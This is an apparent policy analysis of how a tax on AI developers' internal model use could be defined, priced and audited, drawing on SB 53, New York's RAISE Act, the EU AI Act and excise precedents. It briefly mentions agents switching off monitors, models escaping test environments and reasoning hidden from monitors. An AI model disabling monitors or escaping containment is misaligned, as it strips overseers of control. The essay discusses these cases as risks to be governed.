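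SB 53 defines "deploy" but not internal use. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party, except when the developer gives access mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. A tax could use the same exception to prevent a company from claiming to have released a model when only outside testers have it.

New York's version is nearly the same. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's thresholds and its summaries every three months, but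 a developer that wants a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

Two other differences matter more for a tax. Large developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services and share the cost of administering the law, so the state will have a list of payers and a way to bill them. The act also exempts accredited universities in New York doing academic research on AI. This exemption depends on who does the research, so a company can't qualify by calling its own work research. Representative Casar's token tax bill also has an exclusion for research, which could be much wider.

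The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret because it treats models and systems separately. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act applies to a developer that puts a system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". For a general-purpose model on its own, the Act refers only to placing it on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but finds one argument for coverage the most persuasive. The argument is that a model usually has to become part of a system to be useful inside a company, and under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model that its developer builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service.

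The same recital exempts a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a developer's invoices might qualify, but one that writes the training code for the developer's next product probably wouldn't, though the company could argue that its engineers would have written the code without it. A frontier developer would also need to check how the recital applies to models with systemic risk, whose developers have the strictest duties. The Act separately excludes systems built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for this exclusion.

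The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires more detail about internal use than either state does. Pistillo reports that signatories must describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to use other AI to develop the model over the next six months. But Kwon and Casper point out that these reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

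### Three gaps a tax could inherit

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws, and a tax that copied their wording would probably have the same gaps. One is unclear scope. Neither state explains how much use is "extensive", or whether the word refers to hours, tokens or how much the company relies on the results. In a reporting law, this vagueness may mean the regulator misses out on a few summaries. In a tax, it would create a valuable exemption for any developer that could persuade a court its use was not extensive. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a different problem of scope. It would require developers to hand over information about advanced models, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

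The laws are also written as if a model changes only when its developer releases a new version, but engineers may train an internal model further every day, give it new tools every week, and copy it into several variants. Under both state laws, the developer sets the criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A tax can avoid this problem by covering a model and everything derived from it, so no one has to decide when a variant becomes a new model.

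The remaining problem is that a regulator can't demand records of a model it doesn't know exists. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of their internal inference goes to models doing sensitive internal work, but they don't include this among the four disclosures they would prioritize. For a tax, the simplest remedy is to require every company that trains a large enough model to file a return, even if it reports no taxable use.

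### Four candidate definitions

To compare possible definitions, suppose a developer's models process 1 trillion tokens internally in a month. The table shows an invented breakdown of those tokens. "Frontier" here means trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Internal work | Tokens (billions) | All internal inference | Unreleased models | Privileged tasks | Models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
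| Unreleased frontier model runs research agents | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased frontier model does office work | 50 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Released frontier model writes training code | 250 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Released frontier model does office work | 200 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small released model writes training data | 200 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total covered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 750 | 800 |

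Taxing all inference by the developer's own staff and systems covers everything in the table and leaves little room for argument about what kind of work a model was doing. But a developer could move its researchers into a subsidiary, or pay a contractor to run the agents, and then claim that the staff and systems using the model were not its own. It could also describe a job as training rather than inference. If every token is taxed at the same rate, the tax also gives the developer no reason to replace risky internal uses with harmless ones.

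A tax on unreleased models targets the period when staff have a stronger model than customers do. METR's early-2026 assessment of leading developers, which Pistillo cites, found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The tax would end at release, even if the developer kept using the model in the same way. It could also miss internal systems built on released models. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, uses Gemini models and has improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of those models.

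Under this definition, a developer could also easily relabel a model as released by selling a few tokens to one friendly customer, or by releasing a weaker version under the same name and keeping the stronger one for internal use. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of its training. Under a tax on unreleased models, the developer and the tax authority could disagree over whether releasing the final version also released the earlier snapshots.

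Charnock and colleagues offer a definition based on "privileged tasks", which are AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the company develops and runs its models. The definition covers both released and unreleased models and excludes office work, so it fits the arguments about risk better than the other candidate definitions.

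But privileged tasks are different from privileged access. An agent that tidies documentation may have permission to rewrite training code, and a definition based on tasks would miss it. A definition based on access would miss a model that writes practice questions for its successor, since that model may have no permissions at all. Task labels are also easier to change than access. A manager can quickly rename a research project "product support", but a model without permission to change the training code can't do much work on it.

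A training-compute threshold covers every use of a sufficiently powerful model and is relatively easy to check. However, a smaller model can learn from a larger one's output and do much of the same work. SB 53 counts the compute used to modify an earlier model, but a company could argue that a small model trained from scratch on a large model's answers is a new model. Training compute also doesn't reflect how long a model runs on each problem. Charnock and colleagues note that more compute during inference can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

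A threshold based on measured capability would deal with some of these cases, but the developer usually runs the tests and would pay less tax if the model did badly on them. The EU's code already lets signatories define their own risk tiers. This is reasonable for a safety programme, but tiers that developers set themselves would be a poor basis for deciding who owes tax.

Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off between criteria based on what a system does, which are well targeted but depend on reports that regulators can't easily verify, and mechanical limits, which are verifiable but cover too much or too little. Combining the two works better than choosing one. A compute threshold can determine which models the tax covers, and tasks and permissions can determine which tokens are taxed at a higher rate. In the example, the tax would cover 800 billion tokens, of which 550 billion would be privileged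 and taxed at the higher rate. A developer that successfully relabelled a privileged job as ordinary would still owe the ordinary rate on it.

### Hard cases

When a model attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, it is doing inference, even though the purpose is training. A tax that excluded this inference would miss incidents like OpenAI's in September and would let a developer exempt ordinary work by attaching a score to it. If an agent fixes a real bug and the company uses the result to update the model, the same tokens are used for both ordinary work and training. Counting all generated attempts is therefore safer. Pretraining can stay outside the tax, because the model is predicting existing text rather than producing its own.

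This also requires a rule for when a model becomes taxable, since a model still in training may not yet have used 10^26 operations. SB 53 again has useful wording, because it counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. A tax could cover the model's output from the start of such a run.

Generating synthetic data should count as privileged use, even when the model has no access to anything sensitive, because the data is used to train another model. The volumes may be large, so developers would have a reason to use a smaller model that the tax doesn't cover. That would reduce the tax they owe and perhaps also the risk, unless the smaller model got most of its capabilities from the larger one.

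The tax rate for coding assistance with a released model depends on the assistant's permissions. An engineer who uses it to repair the company's billing page is doing what many customers do, so the ordinary rate is enough. If the same assistant can change training code or switch off a monitor, as one of OpenAI's agents did in October, its use is privileged. The developer should have to show which permissions the assistant had, and if it can't, the higher rate should apply.

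A tax can adopt the definition of an affiliate used in both state laws, which covers any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. This would stop a developer from avoiding the tax by moving its researchers into a subsidiary, as Chinese manufacturers moved production to related companies. The definition would not cover a partner in which the developer owns a minority stake. Contractors need a rule based on whose work they do. If a contractor runs agents on the developer's training code, the agents' tokens would count as internal use even if the contractor paid for them. The developer should get credit for any external tax on those tokens, so that the same use isn't taxed twice.

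Selected customers with early access are external users, whether or not they pay. The external tax should therefore count free access too. If it is a percentage tax, free access needs an assigned price. But if outside experts have access mainly to test the model, their tokens are part of the developer's own testing. If internal use is taxed both before and after release, it matters little whether giving early access to 20 companies counts as a release.

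Location is harder to settle. According to Pistillo, the EU's AI Act may apply when a system runs abroad but staff in the EU use its output. New York's act covers a model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Both rules work for reporting, because two regulators can read the same report. But if both places taxed every token, the developer would pay twice. A tax would need to divide the tokens between them, for example by where the staff directing the work are based.

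### Safety tests

Taxing safety tests gives developers a reason to run fewer of them, but exempting them gives developers a reason to label other work as safety testing. Charging a higher rate for the privileged tasks listed by Charnock and colleagues would discourage safety tests even more, because the list includes evaluations and safety research. They included these tasks because outsiders need to know about them, which is a good reason to require disclosure but not to charge a higher rate.

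The second problem is just as real, because a test of whether a model can do AI research looks much like AI research. In both, the model writes code, runs experiments and tries to improve a result. A developer could give its agents a real research problem, record a score and keep the improved code. OpenAI described one of its 2026 incidents as occurring both in internal use and in an evaluation, though nothing suggests that the company was trying to avoid a tax. Testing is also not always safe, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

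One compromise is to exempt a test only if the developer uses the results to measure the model or its safeguards, and does not put the code, data or findings into a product or another model. This would exclude research projects disguised as tests. It would also exclude some real safety work, such as using failed tests as training examples to correct the model, so a drafter might explicitly allow that use.

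A cap on exempt testing limits the tax lost to any remaining relabelling. If exempt tests can't exceed 5% of the model's taxed internal use, at most about 48 billion of 1 trillion internal tokens would be exempt, and even a completely dishonest developer would owe at least the ordinary rate on the rest. A new model also needs a minimum allowance, because much of its testing should happen before it does any other work. Testing above the cap would be taxed at the ordinary rate, not the privileged one, so a developer that passed off privileged work as testing could still save more than 5% of its tax. The saving would grow with the gap between the two rates.

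Another approach is to tax all tests and refund the tax once an independent evaluator confirms they were genuine. This protects against relabelling better than relying on the developer's own description, but evaluators would need access to sensitive results, and developers would have to wait for their money. The government could also refuse the refund if a model escaped its test environment. This would reward careful containment but give developers a reason to hide escapes, so the law would need a much larger penalty for failing to report one.

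Monitoring needs separate treatment because it runs all the time. A monitor that reads everything an agent does may process as many tokens as the agent, so taxing it could nearly double the tax on closely supervised work. Its token use might also exceed any cap on testing. A technical limit can replace the cap. A monitor could be exempt if its only permissions are to read records, raise alerts and stop the run, because a research agent could do little useful work with those permissions.

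### A sample definition

The following wording puts these choices together. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A *covered model* is a general-purpose model that a company has trained, or has begun to train, with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations in total. It includes every later version, and any model trained mainly on a covered model's output.
2. *Internal use* is every token that a covered model reads or generates in producing output for its developer, an affiliate, or a contractor working for either, whether or not customers can also use the model. It includes attempts generated in reinforcement learning and access given to outsiders mainly to develop or test the model. It excludes pretraining.
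3. Internal use is *privileged* if the model can change code, weights or systems that train, run, secure or monitor AI models, or if its output helps to train a different model. The developer must prove that a use is not privileged.
4. Tests are *exempt* if the developer uses their output only to measure or correct the model or its safeguards, and the model stays within the test environment. The exemption covers up to 5% of the model's taxed internal use in a year, or 20 billion tokens if that is more. Further tests pay the ordinary rate. Monitors that can only read, raise alerts and stop runs are exempt without limit.

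| Case | Result under the sample definition |
|---|---|
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | Internal use; privileged if the model has the listed permissions |
| A covered model writes training data for another model | Privileged |
| Safety test that stays contained | Exempt up to the cap, then ordinary rate |
| Safety test in which the model breaks out | Taxed |
| Released model repairs the billing page | Ordinary rate |
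| Released model can edit training code | Privileged |
| Research subsidiary or contractor runs the agents | Same as if the developer ran them |
| Selected customers get early access | External use, even if free |
| Outside experts test the model | Treated as the developer's own test |

Unlike the state laws, the sample has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a laboratory that sells nothing. Most small companies would still fall outside it because of the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations.

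The phrase "trained mainly on a covered model's output" would probably cause the most disputes. Developers mix synthetic data with other material, so a company could dispute whether the share was 45% or 55%. A fixed percentage would be clearer, though developers would then keep the share just below it. The compute threshold will also become outdated if smaller models grow more capable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update its definition of a frontier model. A tax could follow the same timetable, provided changes apply only to later use, so developers know which tokens are taxable when they run the model.

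## Charging for use that involves no sale

US excise regulations (eCFR) define a sale as an agreement in which a seller transfers property in goods to a buyer for "a consideration called the price". When a developer runs its own model, there is no buyer and no price. A tax on internal use therefore needs a different taxable event, and a percentage tax also needs someone to assign a price. US and EU tax laws already have rules for both problems, which arose long ago in other industries because refineries burn their own fuel and manufacturers use their own products.

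### Laws that tax a producer's own use

The simplest rule is section 4218 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which applies to certain federal taxes on manufactured goods. According to OpenJurist's *26 USC 4218*, a manufacturer that uses its own taxable article owes tax "in the same manner as if such article were sold by him". If the tax depends on the price, the Treasury determines what "such or similar articles" sell for in ordinary trade and taxes that amount. Congress could adapt this wording to tax a developer on the tokens its own staff use, but it would need to pass a new law because the existing taxes do not cover tokens.

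Section 4218 has a stricter rule for tyres. A tyre maker owes the tax if it uses its own tyres or sells them as part of something else, such as a lorry. A similar rule would suit a developer that stops selling tokens to software companies and uses its model to write competing software. The developer would owe tax on the tokens even though its customers bought only the software.

The EU's value added tax (VAT) covers less of a developer's own use. Each business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases, so the cost falls on final consumers. For example, a software company that pays €20 of VAT on tokens subtracts that €20 from the VAT it owes on its sales. But if the company's owner used those tokens for a hobby, he would be a final consumer and would have paid no VAT.

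Articles 16 and 26 of the VAT Directive, in the 2006 text on EUR-Lex, treat private use of a business's goods or services as a sale. Tax lawyers call this a deemed supply. Article 16 covers goods and Article 26 covers services, and both include private use by staff. Running a model is a service, so a developer could owe VAT when an employee uses its model free of charge to plan a holiday.

Articles 18 and 27 allow member states to go further and tax what a business supplies to itself for business purposes, but only if the business could not have deducted all the VAT on the same thing bought from another company. Banks are a common example. Most of their services are exempt from VAT, so they cannot deduct the VAT on what they buy to provide those services. A bank that buys an AI service therefore bears VAT that a bank with its own model avoids, and Article 27 lets a country remove that advantage.

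A frontier developer normally sells taxable services, so it could deduct the VAT and Article 27 would not apply. VAT can therefore apply when an employee uses the model to plan a holiday, but not when agents write training code for the next model.

A risk tax that copied another VAT rule could widen the gap. Article 11 lets a country treat closely linked companies as a single taxable person, so that sales between them are not taxed. Treating a developer and its research subsidiary as one taxpayer makes a tax on internal use harder to avoid. But if the tax covers only sales, this treatment also removes the tax on tokens the subsidiary buys from its parent.

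Under EU energy law, a refinery that runs its lorries on its own petrol owes tax on that petrol. Article 21 of *Council Directive 2003/96/EC* (2003), usually known as the Energy Taxation Directive, exempts fuel that a refinery produces on its site and burns there to make more fuel, for example in its furnaces. Fuel that it uses for other purposes, "in particular for the propulsion of vehicles", is taxable.

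The directive also taxes electricity that nobody buys. Tax on electricity normally becomes due when a distributor supplies it, and Article 21 counts any entity that generates electricity for its own use as a distributor. In principle, a data centre in the EU that runs its own gas turbines owes tax on their output. Countries that tax the fuel instead may exempt small producers. EU governments have tried to revise the directive, but a compromise text failed in November 2025 for lack of unanimous support, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Energy Taxation Directive (ETD)*.

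### AI that builds the next AI

These laws mostly exempt products that a company uses to make other taxable products. Suppose a 10% tax applies to both a $100 part and the $300 machine that its manufacturer builds with it. Taxing both raises $40 instead of the $30 from the machine alone, but it taxes the part's value twice, because the machine's price already includes the part. Section 4218 avoids this by exempting an article that its manufacturer uses as material for, or as a component of, another taxable article it makes. CounselStack's *Certain tax-free sales* contains a matching exemption for an article that the manufacturer sells to another company for further manufacture. The government loses little revenue, because it collects tax on the finished product.

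A developer could make the same argument about AI. Its agents help build the next model, and that model's tokens will be taxable when customers buy them. If 80% of a developer's internal tokens go into building the next model, an exemption for inputs would remove 80% of the tax on internal use. The remaining tax would fall mostly on office work, which is less likely to lead to loss of control.

How much of this work was exempt would depend on the exact wording. Section 4218 exempts "material", which usually means something that goes into the product. Training data written by a model fits this fairly well. An agent that finds bugs in training code is more like a machine tool, which helps to make the product without becoming part of it. If the tax used the same word, a model that writes training data might be exempt while one that debugs the training run is taxed.

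An exemption for inputs could also postpone the tax indefinitely. A laboratory that sells nothing might use its first model to build a second, and the second to build a third. It could describe each model as an input to the next and owe nothing until it sold something.

There is no reason to delay a corrective tax until the product is finished. If an agent escapes during research, the harm happens then, and a tax on the next model's sales doesn't make the escape less likely. Taxing both the model used in research and the next model doesn't count the same harm twice, because each can cause harm of its own whenever it runs.

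Congress has removed or narrowed the exemption for inputs in at least two taxes. One is the coal tax, which govinfo's *§ 4121. Imposition of tax* sets at a rate per ton. A single sentence in section 4218 removes the exemption for coal, so a mining company that uses its own coal to make another taxable product still pays the tax.

The other is a tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which took effect in 1990. It doesn't need a deemed sale, because OpenJurist's *26 USC 4681* applies it to any listed chemical "sold or used" by the company that makes or imports it. govinfo's *§ 4682. Definitions and special rules* exempts a chemical used to make another chemical only if the process "entirely" consumes it. A fully consumed chemical can't reach the ozone layer, but if any of it remains, the company pays the tax even if it used the chemical as an input.

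The closest AI equivalent to a fully consumed chemical is probably a safety test that stays inside its test environment and whose output the developer discards. An agent that writes training code is different because its work affects the next model.

The table shows what would probably happen to agents that build the next model if an AI tax copied each rule.

| Rule | Own use that the rule taxes | Own use that it exempts | Agents that build the next model |
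|---|---|---|---|
| VAT Directive, Articles 16 and 26 | Private use | Business use | Exempt |
| VAT Directive, Articles 18 and 27 | Business use, if the VAT would not be fully deductible and the country chooses to tax it | Other business use | Exempt at most developers |
| Section 4218, general rule | Most use by the manufacturer | Material for another taxable article | Partly exempt |
| Section 4218, coal | All use by the producer | None | Taxed |
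| Energy Taxation Directive, Article 21(3) | Vehicles and other purposes unrelated to making energy products | Fuel burned on site to make energy products | Exempt |
| Tax on ozone-depleting chemicals | Most use by the manufacturer or importer | Chemicals entirely consumed in making others | Taxed |

The coal and ozone rules are better models for a risk tax than the more familiar VAT rules.

### One month's bill under five charges

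Once the law covers internal use, a government has to choose what to charge for. It could charge a percentage of an assigned token price, a fixed sum per token, a fixed sum per hour of computing, a tax on electricity, or a flat fee for each model the developer uses internally.

Suppose that in a month of 720 hours, a developer sells 200 trillion tokens to customers at $3 per million. Its staff and agents use another 50 trillion tokens from one unreleased model. External use occupies 100,000 chips and internal use 50,000, so the unreleased model needs twice as much computing per token. Each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so external use draws 200 megawatts and internal use draws 100 megawatts.

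| Charge | Rate | External use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of value, with internal tokens priced like a comparable $10 model | 2% | $12 million | $10 million |
| Percentage of value, with internal tokens priced at their $2 cost | 2% | $12 million | $2 million |
| Fixed sum per token | 50 cents per million | $100 million | $25 million |
| Computing hours | 10 cents per chip-hour | $7.2 million | $3.6 million |
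| Electricity | 1 cent per kWh | $1.44 million | $720,000 |
| Flat fee | $5 million per internally deployed model | $0 | $5 million |

The rates for value, tokens and electricity come from the proposals by Representative Casar, Mark Cuban and Representative Salinas, while the other two are invented. A government could set any of them ten times higher or lower, so the totals are less informative than how each charge treats internal compared with external use.

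Taxes on internal and external use can be compared per token, or by how the developer's tax bill changes when it moves one chip from serving customers to research for an hour. In that hour, the chip could produce about 2.78 million tokens for customers or 1.39 million tokens from the unreleased model.

| Charge | Tax on an internal token, relative to an external one | Change in the tax bill when a chip moves to research for an hour |
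|---|---|---|
| Percentage of value, $10 price | 3.3 times | Up 11 cents |
| Percentage of value, $2 cost | 0.67 times | Down 11 cents |
| Fixed sum per token | The same | Down 69 cents |
| Computing hours | 2 times | No change |
| Electricity | 2 times | No change |
| Flat fee | No charge per token | No change |

A fixed sum per token taxes internal and external tokens at the same rate, but the developer still pays less tax if it moves chips to research. An hour of a chip's time incurs $1.39 in tax if it serves customers and 69 cents if it runs the slower unreleased model. The lower tax would be reasonable if internal tokens were no riskier than external ones, because the chip produces half as many tokens after the move. But if an internal token is more than twice as risky, the move increases the risk while reducing the tax. The internal rate would have to be $1 per million tokens, twice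 the external rate, to remove the tax saving in this example.

The developer can also lower its token count by changing its tokenizer. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for each family of models partly because tokenizers differ. Customers might object if a strange new tokenizer changed their bills, but internal use involves no customers. A tax could avoid this problem by counting the text with one standard tokenizer, whichever tokenizer the model uses.

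A standard tokenizer can't count reasoning that never becomes text, so a developer could reduce its token tax by training its models to do more of their reasoning inside the network. This would also remove the text that human and AI monitors read to find out what an agent is planning, so a high tax per token could make internal use harder to supervise. The developer would probably need other reasons to change its models this much, but a safety tax shouldn't add to them.

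Timing is another problem, because a developer can store a model's output. If it expects a higher rate in January, it can generate a year's worth of training data in December. The ozone tax had a rule for such stockpiling. When the rate rises on 1 January, a company that has bought chemicals for resale or further manufacture owes the difference between the old tax and the new, according to govinfo. An AI tax could charge a similar difference on stored training data, though a developer might find old data harder to count than chemicals.

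**Computing hours.** A charge on every chip-hour applies regardless of who uses the model, whether the model is public or how the developer describes the job. Moving a chip from serving customers to research doesn't change the tax. The rate can be set without a token price, and the charge also covers reasoning that produces no text. In their comparison of taxes on automation, Irwin and colleagues rate a similar tax, on FLOPs, as high for auditability as a token tax, but consider it a greater risk to innovation.

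Because the charge is this broad, it also covers computing that a designer may want to exempt. If the developer uses another 100,000 chips for pretraining, it owes a further $7.2 million, as much as it pays for all its external use. Exempting pretraining would require inspectors to decide which jobs were training, one of the disputes this charge would otherwise avoid. The law also has to adjust the rate for chip performance. Otherwise, if a new chip does twice as much work in an hour, the tax per token halves.

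**Electricity.** Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already measure data centres' electricity use, but that separating AI from other computing is much harder. They ask, for example, whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. They also report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which makes electricity the only one of the five charges with a direct US precedent in the industry.

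At 1 cent per kWh, the tax adds 0.72% to the $100 million cost of producing the developer's internal tokens, which is too little to change much internal use. A higher rate would encourage the developer to buy more efficient chips, which would help the environment but wouldn't make the agents safer. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may also respond by moving computing abroad.

A tax on reserved electricity capacity, which Faivre and Cen mention as a way to make demand steadier, could even increase internal use. A developer that has already paid for capacity has a reason to run research agents at night, when demand is low, because the electricity they use adds nothing to the tax.

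Under a flat fee of $5 million per model, a developer owes the same amount whether its unreleased model processes 1 trillion tokens or 500 trillion. That comes to $5 per million tokens in the first case and 1 cent in the second. The fee discourages the developer from introducing another internal model but, once paid, gives it no reason to use the model less. A small laboratory trying out one model also pays as much as a company with 30,000 agents. The law would have to count a model and its later versions as one model, or the developer would owe a new fee after every update.

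### Putting a price on tokens that nobody buys

Only the percentage tax requires a price for internal tokens. When staff use a released model, that price can be taken from the developer's price list. Anthropic has already valued its internal use of Claude at its customer prices. An unreleased model may have no price, and the laws on deemed sales contain more than one method for setting it.

Section 4218 uses the price of similar articles. The VAT Directive uses several methods, depending on the case:

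- Article 74 values goods that a business uses itself at the purchase price of similar goods, or at cost if there is no purchase price.
- Article 75 values free services for private use at their full cost to the business.
- Article 77 values services that a business supplies for its own business purposes at their open market value, which Article 72 defines as what a customer would pay an independent supplier under fair competition. If no comparable service exists, the value must be at least the full cost.

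For the invented developer, each method leads to a different bill.

| Basis for the price | Price per million tokens | Tax on internal use at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $2 | $2 million |
| Developer's best released model | $3 | $3 million |
| Cost including training, spread over 500 trillion tokens | $4 | $4 million |
| Comparable model, with a 30% discount for bulk use | $7 | $7 million |
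| Norm rate | $8 | $8 million |
| Comparable model at its full price | $10 | $10 million |
| Cost including training, spread over 100 trillion tokens | $12 | $12 million |

The price can also determine whether internal use affects the tax owed. Casar's bill would charge the larger of two amounts, so a price of $10 would add $4 million to this developer's tax and a price of $2 would add nothing.

A comparable price works well if another company sells a similar model, but the strongest unreleased models may have no equivalent on the market. The developer would argue that its own released model, at $3, is the closest match, while the tax authority might prefer a rival's $10 model. Even if they agreed on the $10 model, the developer could argue for a lower price, because Article 72 refers to a customer "at the same marketing stage" and a customer that bought 50 trillion tokens a month would probably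 get a discount.

Prices also depend on the task, because developers often charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose the comparable model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If a quarter of the tokens are written, the average price is $10 per million. A research agent that reads an entire codebase to change a few lines might write only 5% of its tokens, for an average of $6. The law should therefore price the two kinds separately instead of using one average.

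If the developer later releases the model, the authority could recalculate the tax with the actual price. At a release price of $15, the developer would owe $15 million for the month, $5 million more than under the $10 estimate. Recalculating would correct some errors in the estimates, but it would give the developer another reason to delay the release or to launch at a low price. It would also be impossible for a model that is never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

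Developers can calculate a cost for any model, but they have to decide what to include. In the example, running the model costs $2 per million tokens. If training it cost $1 billion and the developer expects it to process 500 trillion tokens over its lifetime, training adds another $2 per million. If the model never reaches customers and processes only 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 per million. Nobody knows the lifetime total in the first month, and the developer pays less tax if it predicts a higher one.

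A tax based on cost also falls when the developer becomes more efficient. If engineers halve the running cost, the tax on each token halves, even though the model can do the same things as before. The developer might also lower the tax by renting its chips from an affiliate at an artificially low price. Article 80 of the VAT Directive addresses some similar cases by letting member states tax transactions between linked parties at open market value.

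Under a **norm rate**, the tax authority sets a standard price, such as $8 per million tokens for any unreleased model above a training threshold. The developer can't change this price by altering its accounts or launching at a discount. Irwin and colleagues propose norm rates for a related problem. If an audit can't confirm how many tokens a company has sold, they would fall back on a rate derived from average token use.

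A norm rate loses revenue if developers can replace it by proving a lower value. Suppose the norm is $10, and three developers' models are worth $6, $10 and $15. The first developer proves its lower value and the others accept the norm, so the average taxable price is $8.67 instead of the true average of $10.33. Setting the norm near the top of the plausible range would reduce this loss, as would letting the tax authority prove a higher value.

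For a percentage tax, the most workable approach is to value internal use at the developer's own customer price if the same model is already on sale, and otherwise at a norm rate, with full cost as the minimum. The prices of similar models can help the authority set the norm, but they are a poor rule for individual cases because the strongest models are the hardest to compare with others. A fixed sum per token avoids the need for a valuation, which adds little to a risk tax because price is only a rough guide to danger.

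### Which charge follows the risk most closely

A risk tax should fall when a developer makes its work safer and rise when the work becomes more dangerous. The next table applies this test to four changes the developer might make.

| Change | Likely effect on risk | Percentage of a comparable price | Fixed sum per token | Computing hours | Electricity | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes agents' permission to change training code | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
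| Moves office work from the unreleased model to a cheaper released one | Slightly lower | Lower | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Buys chips that do the same work with half the power | Same | Same | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Runs research agents for twice as long | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same |

None of the five charges rewards the first change, even though privileged access is one of the main reasons to think internal use is riskier. In their basic form, the charges measure how much a model runs or how valuable it is, but not what it can damage.

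The ozone tax raised a similar problem, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. The tax multiplies a base amount per pound by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor. govinfo lists a factor of 0.1 for methyl chloroform, 1 for the refrigerant CFC-12 and 10 for Halon-1301, a chemical used in fire extinguishers. The tax on a pound of Halon-1301 is therefore 100 times the tax on a pound of methyl chloroform, regardless of their prices. This gives a company a reason to switch to a less harmful chemical even if it uses the same number of pounds.

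A token tax could work the same way, with a base amount per million tokens and a higher factor for privileged use. Suppose the invented developer uses 50 trillion internal tokens a month, 40 trillion for research agents that can change training code and 10 trillion for office work. With a base of 50 cents and an illustrative factor of 5 for privileged use, the monthly tax is $100 million on the research tokens and $5 million on the office tokens. If the developer removes the permission to change training code from agents that use 4 trillion tokens, it saves $8 million a month without using the models any less. If the base were a tenth as high, the saving would be $800,000 a month, and the developer would still have an incentive to remove the permission.

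The comparison with ozone has limits. Scientists can estimate how much ozone a pound of a chemical destroys, and the answer doesn't depend on which company owns it. Nobody has measured how much more dangerous an internal token is than an external one, and two developers that give their agents the same permissions may supervise them very differently. The factors in an AI tax would be judgements about broad classes of use, and some would be wrong. But charging every token the same amount is also a judgement, because it sets every factor to 1.

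The ozone tax also suggests a way to deal with work that a developer moves abroad. It covers imported products whose manufacturers used ozone-depleting chemicals as a material, with exceptions for very small amounts. A country could similarly tax a model that enters its market if agents abroad helped to build it. This would reduce the advantage of moving research overseas, but the country would need records from foreign data centres, and the developer would owe nothing for a model that never entered the country's market.

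A flat fee could still suit a decision that the developer makes once, such as whether to give a model access to training code. If the fee applied only to models with that access, removing the access would save the entire $5 million a month. Once the developer had decided to pay the fee, however, it would not limit use, so it would work better alongside a per-token charge than in place of one.

Of the five charges, a fixed sum per token, with higher factors for riskier uses, therefore follows the risk most closely. Computing hours are the best alternative when the token count is missing or unreliable, because the authority can convert them into tokens at a norm rate. The invented developer's internal use takes 36 million chip-hours a month and produces about 1.39 million tokens per chip-hour, or 50 trillion tokens in total. If the norm is 2 million tokens per chip-hour, a developer without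 proper records owes tax on 72 trillion tokens instead. At the base rate of 50 cents per million tokens, the tax is $36 million instead of $25 million, so keeping reliable records would save the developer $11 million a month.

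## Metering and auditing internal use

When a customer buys 1 billion tokens at $3 per million, it receives a $3,000 invoice and records it in its own accounts. If the developer reports only 800 million tokens to the tax authority, an auditor can find the other 200 million in the customer's books. The customer would complain if the invoice were too high. When the developer's own agents use 1 billion tokens, only the developer counts them, no price is recorded, and no customer loses money if the count is wrong.

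Kwon and Casper point out that released models also get scrutiny outside the accounts, from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, whereas outsiders cannot observe internal use.

### Records that could replace an invoice

Developers have other records that could together replace an invoice. In the table, a job scheduler is the software that decides which work runs on which chips, and an internal API is the channel through which staff and agents send requests to a model, much as customers do.

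| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which job ran on which chips, and for how long | Whether the job's label is accurate | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips |
| Internal API logs | Tokens that each user or agent read and wrote | Work that bypasses the API | Usually nobody |
| Chip inventory | How many chips the developer has, and of what type | What the chips do | Chip sellers |
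| Power readings | How hard the chips are working | For whom they are working | The electricity supplier |
| Access permissions | Which agents can change training code or security systems | How much those agents run | Usually nobody |

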